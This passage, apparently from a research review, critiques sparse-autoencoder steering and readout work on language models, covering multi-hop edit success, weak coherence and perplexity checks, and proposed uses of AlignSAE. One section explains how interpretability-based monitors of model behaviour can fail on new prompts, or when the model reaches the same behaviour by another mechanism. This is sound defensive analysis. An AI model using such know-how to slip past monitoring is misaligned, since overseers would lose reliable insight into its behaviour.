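Both kinds of experiment suggest that a direct question is a poor test of whether an edit will affect a longer chain of reasoning. But the side effects of editing weights in six layers don't predict those of steering activations in six layers. Steering might do less damage or more, depending on which other computations use the steered activations. An experimenter can also switch it off after one prompt.

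### Steering a task with several steps

Success at steering a single concept is weak evidence that steering will work on tasks with several steps. *AlignSAE* reports a one-hop success rate of 94.8% in its abstract but 84.7% in its results table. Its error analysis counts 154 failures in 1,000 trials, which supports the lower figure. If a two-hop edit required two independent successes at that rate, it would work about 72% of the time, but the actual rate was at most 7.86%.

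Leaving aside answers that are right by accident, the success rate of an edit to an intermediate step is

$$P(\text{target}) = P(\text{edit takes hold}) \times P(\text{model completes the remaining steps} \mid \text{edit takes hold})$$

A one-step test mostly measures the first factor. The second depends on whether later layers use the edited content and whether the model can work out the new answer. An experimenter can check that ability by asking the target question without an edit. If a model names the capital of the state containing Oakland only 60% of the time, changing Texas to California inside the model is unlikely to produce Sacramento much more often.

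Success with a single concept is more informative when the goal is to change the kind of output. At the best strength in the one-hop test, 75.3% of the failed swaps still produced the right kind of answer, such as a university instead of a birth date. This may be enough to steer a text's topic or format, but a multi-step task usually needs a particular entity.

Editing more positions or layers can produce large gains, as in the letter-passing and flag experiments. But the letter-passing result depended on a trained map, so it doesn't predict how well an ordinary concept direction would work at every position.

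Wider edits also affect more computations unrelated to the task. Yang and colleagues report few side effects from their steering, but their tests could easily have missed some. A language model judge rated the one-hop model's text 1.0 out of 5 for coherence before steering, so steering could not have lowered the score.

Their other measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct text a higher probability. They report that steering toward the correct relation reduced perplexity by more than five orders of magnitude, and give a value of about 3,438. If this is the value after steering, the starting value would have been above 300 million. Guessing evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a perplexity of only about 50,000, so the improvement over such a poor baseline is hard to interpret.

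The specificity test from knowledge editing would be more useful here. After swapping Texas for California, one could ask the model who the mayor of Dallas is, and the answer should stay the same. For each additional position or layer edited, one could then compare how much such answers change with how much more often the swap succeeds.

### What a readout can do without control

A feature can be useful for monitoring even if editing it doesn't change the model's behavior. For example, a developer could send risky prompts to a person for review, using the feature that predicted whether Qwen-3.5-27B would resist a false statement.

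A readout can also help someone correct a model through its prompt. In *Legible Failures*, adding the decoded information to the prompt helped DeepSeek-Coder much more than editing the last token did. Readouts can reveal incomplete knowledge edits too. He et al. found the original answer among the edited model's ten most likely tokens in 46% of cases, so the old fact might return in another context.

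Reading an entity out of a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. After first-hop edits with MCircKE, for example, the new intermediate entity rose from a median rank of 1,072 to 34 in the top layer's logit-lens predictions. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the new fact has become part of the reasoning process. The higher rank shows that the entity became easier to read out, but the multi-hop accuracy is much better evidence that the model uses it.

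A monitor's readout may track the behavior only on familiar prompts. If the readout and the behavior depend on a common cause, a new kind of prompt or further training could change the behavior without changing the readout. A monitor based on a direction that the model uses to produce the behavior would be less likely to fail this way, though the model could still produce the same behavior by a different mechanism.

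Yang and colleagues provide unusually direct evidence that reading and control can come apart, by removing parts of their SAE's training objective:

| Training objective | Diagonal accuracy (training data) | Best one-hop swap success |
|---|---|---|
| Full objective | 100% | 84.7% |
| Without the penalty for overlap between slots and free features | 71.1% | 4.6% |
| Without the loss for predicting answers | 17.7% | 72.0% |

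Without the overlap penalty, the slots still identified most relations but gave almost no control. Without the answer loss, they identified relations at close to the chance rate of 16.7%, but steering with them usually worked at 50 times the strength. The best SAE for monitoring may therefore not be the best one for steering.

### The uses proposed for AlignSAE

Yang and colleagues suggest using their slots to edit facts, monitor what knowledge a model accesses, detect bias and find gaps in the model's knowledge. Monitoring is the most plausible use. In a field with a fixed list of relations, such as medicine or finance, a slot could flag a query that seems to involve an unexpected kind of information.

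How accurate the flag needs to be depends on how people use it. In a test with 91 relations, the most active slot was the correct one for 98.7% of training examples and 75.7% of examples with unfamiliar wording or people, compared with 1.1% expected by chance. The 75.7% accuracy might be good enough to track which relations come up most often across many queries, but it would be a poor basis for blocking individual answers, since the flag would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

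Yang and colleagues also say that an active slot can verify that the model is using a relation. This claim is too strong, since they acknowledge elsewhere that the one-to-one match comes from the SAE's training and may not reflect how the model itself represents relations.

The case for fact editing is weaker. A slot represents a relation such as "university", and activating it makes the model answer a different question about the same person. This doesn't change which university the model has stored for that person, and the effect ends when the steering stops. The high one-hop success rate is therefore evidence only that steering can control which fact the model retrieves.

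One proposal for detecting bias is to look for concept slots that are often active together. But the SAE's training rewards making the correct slot more active than all the others, so the slots for two concepts that the model links closely might rarely be active together. A more direct test would be to change one detail in the prompt, such as a person's gender, and check whether the answer changes.

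The last proposal is to treat low diagonal accuracy for a concept as a sign that the model lacks knowledge about it. But in the 91-relation test, the two relations with noticeably lower accuracy had only four and six entities, so the SAE may have had too few examples to learn from. High accuracy can also mislead, because the two-hop model's diagonal accuracy peaked during training well before the model could answer new questions. Testing the model on those questions would reveal the gap in its knowledge without an SAE.
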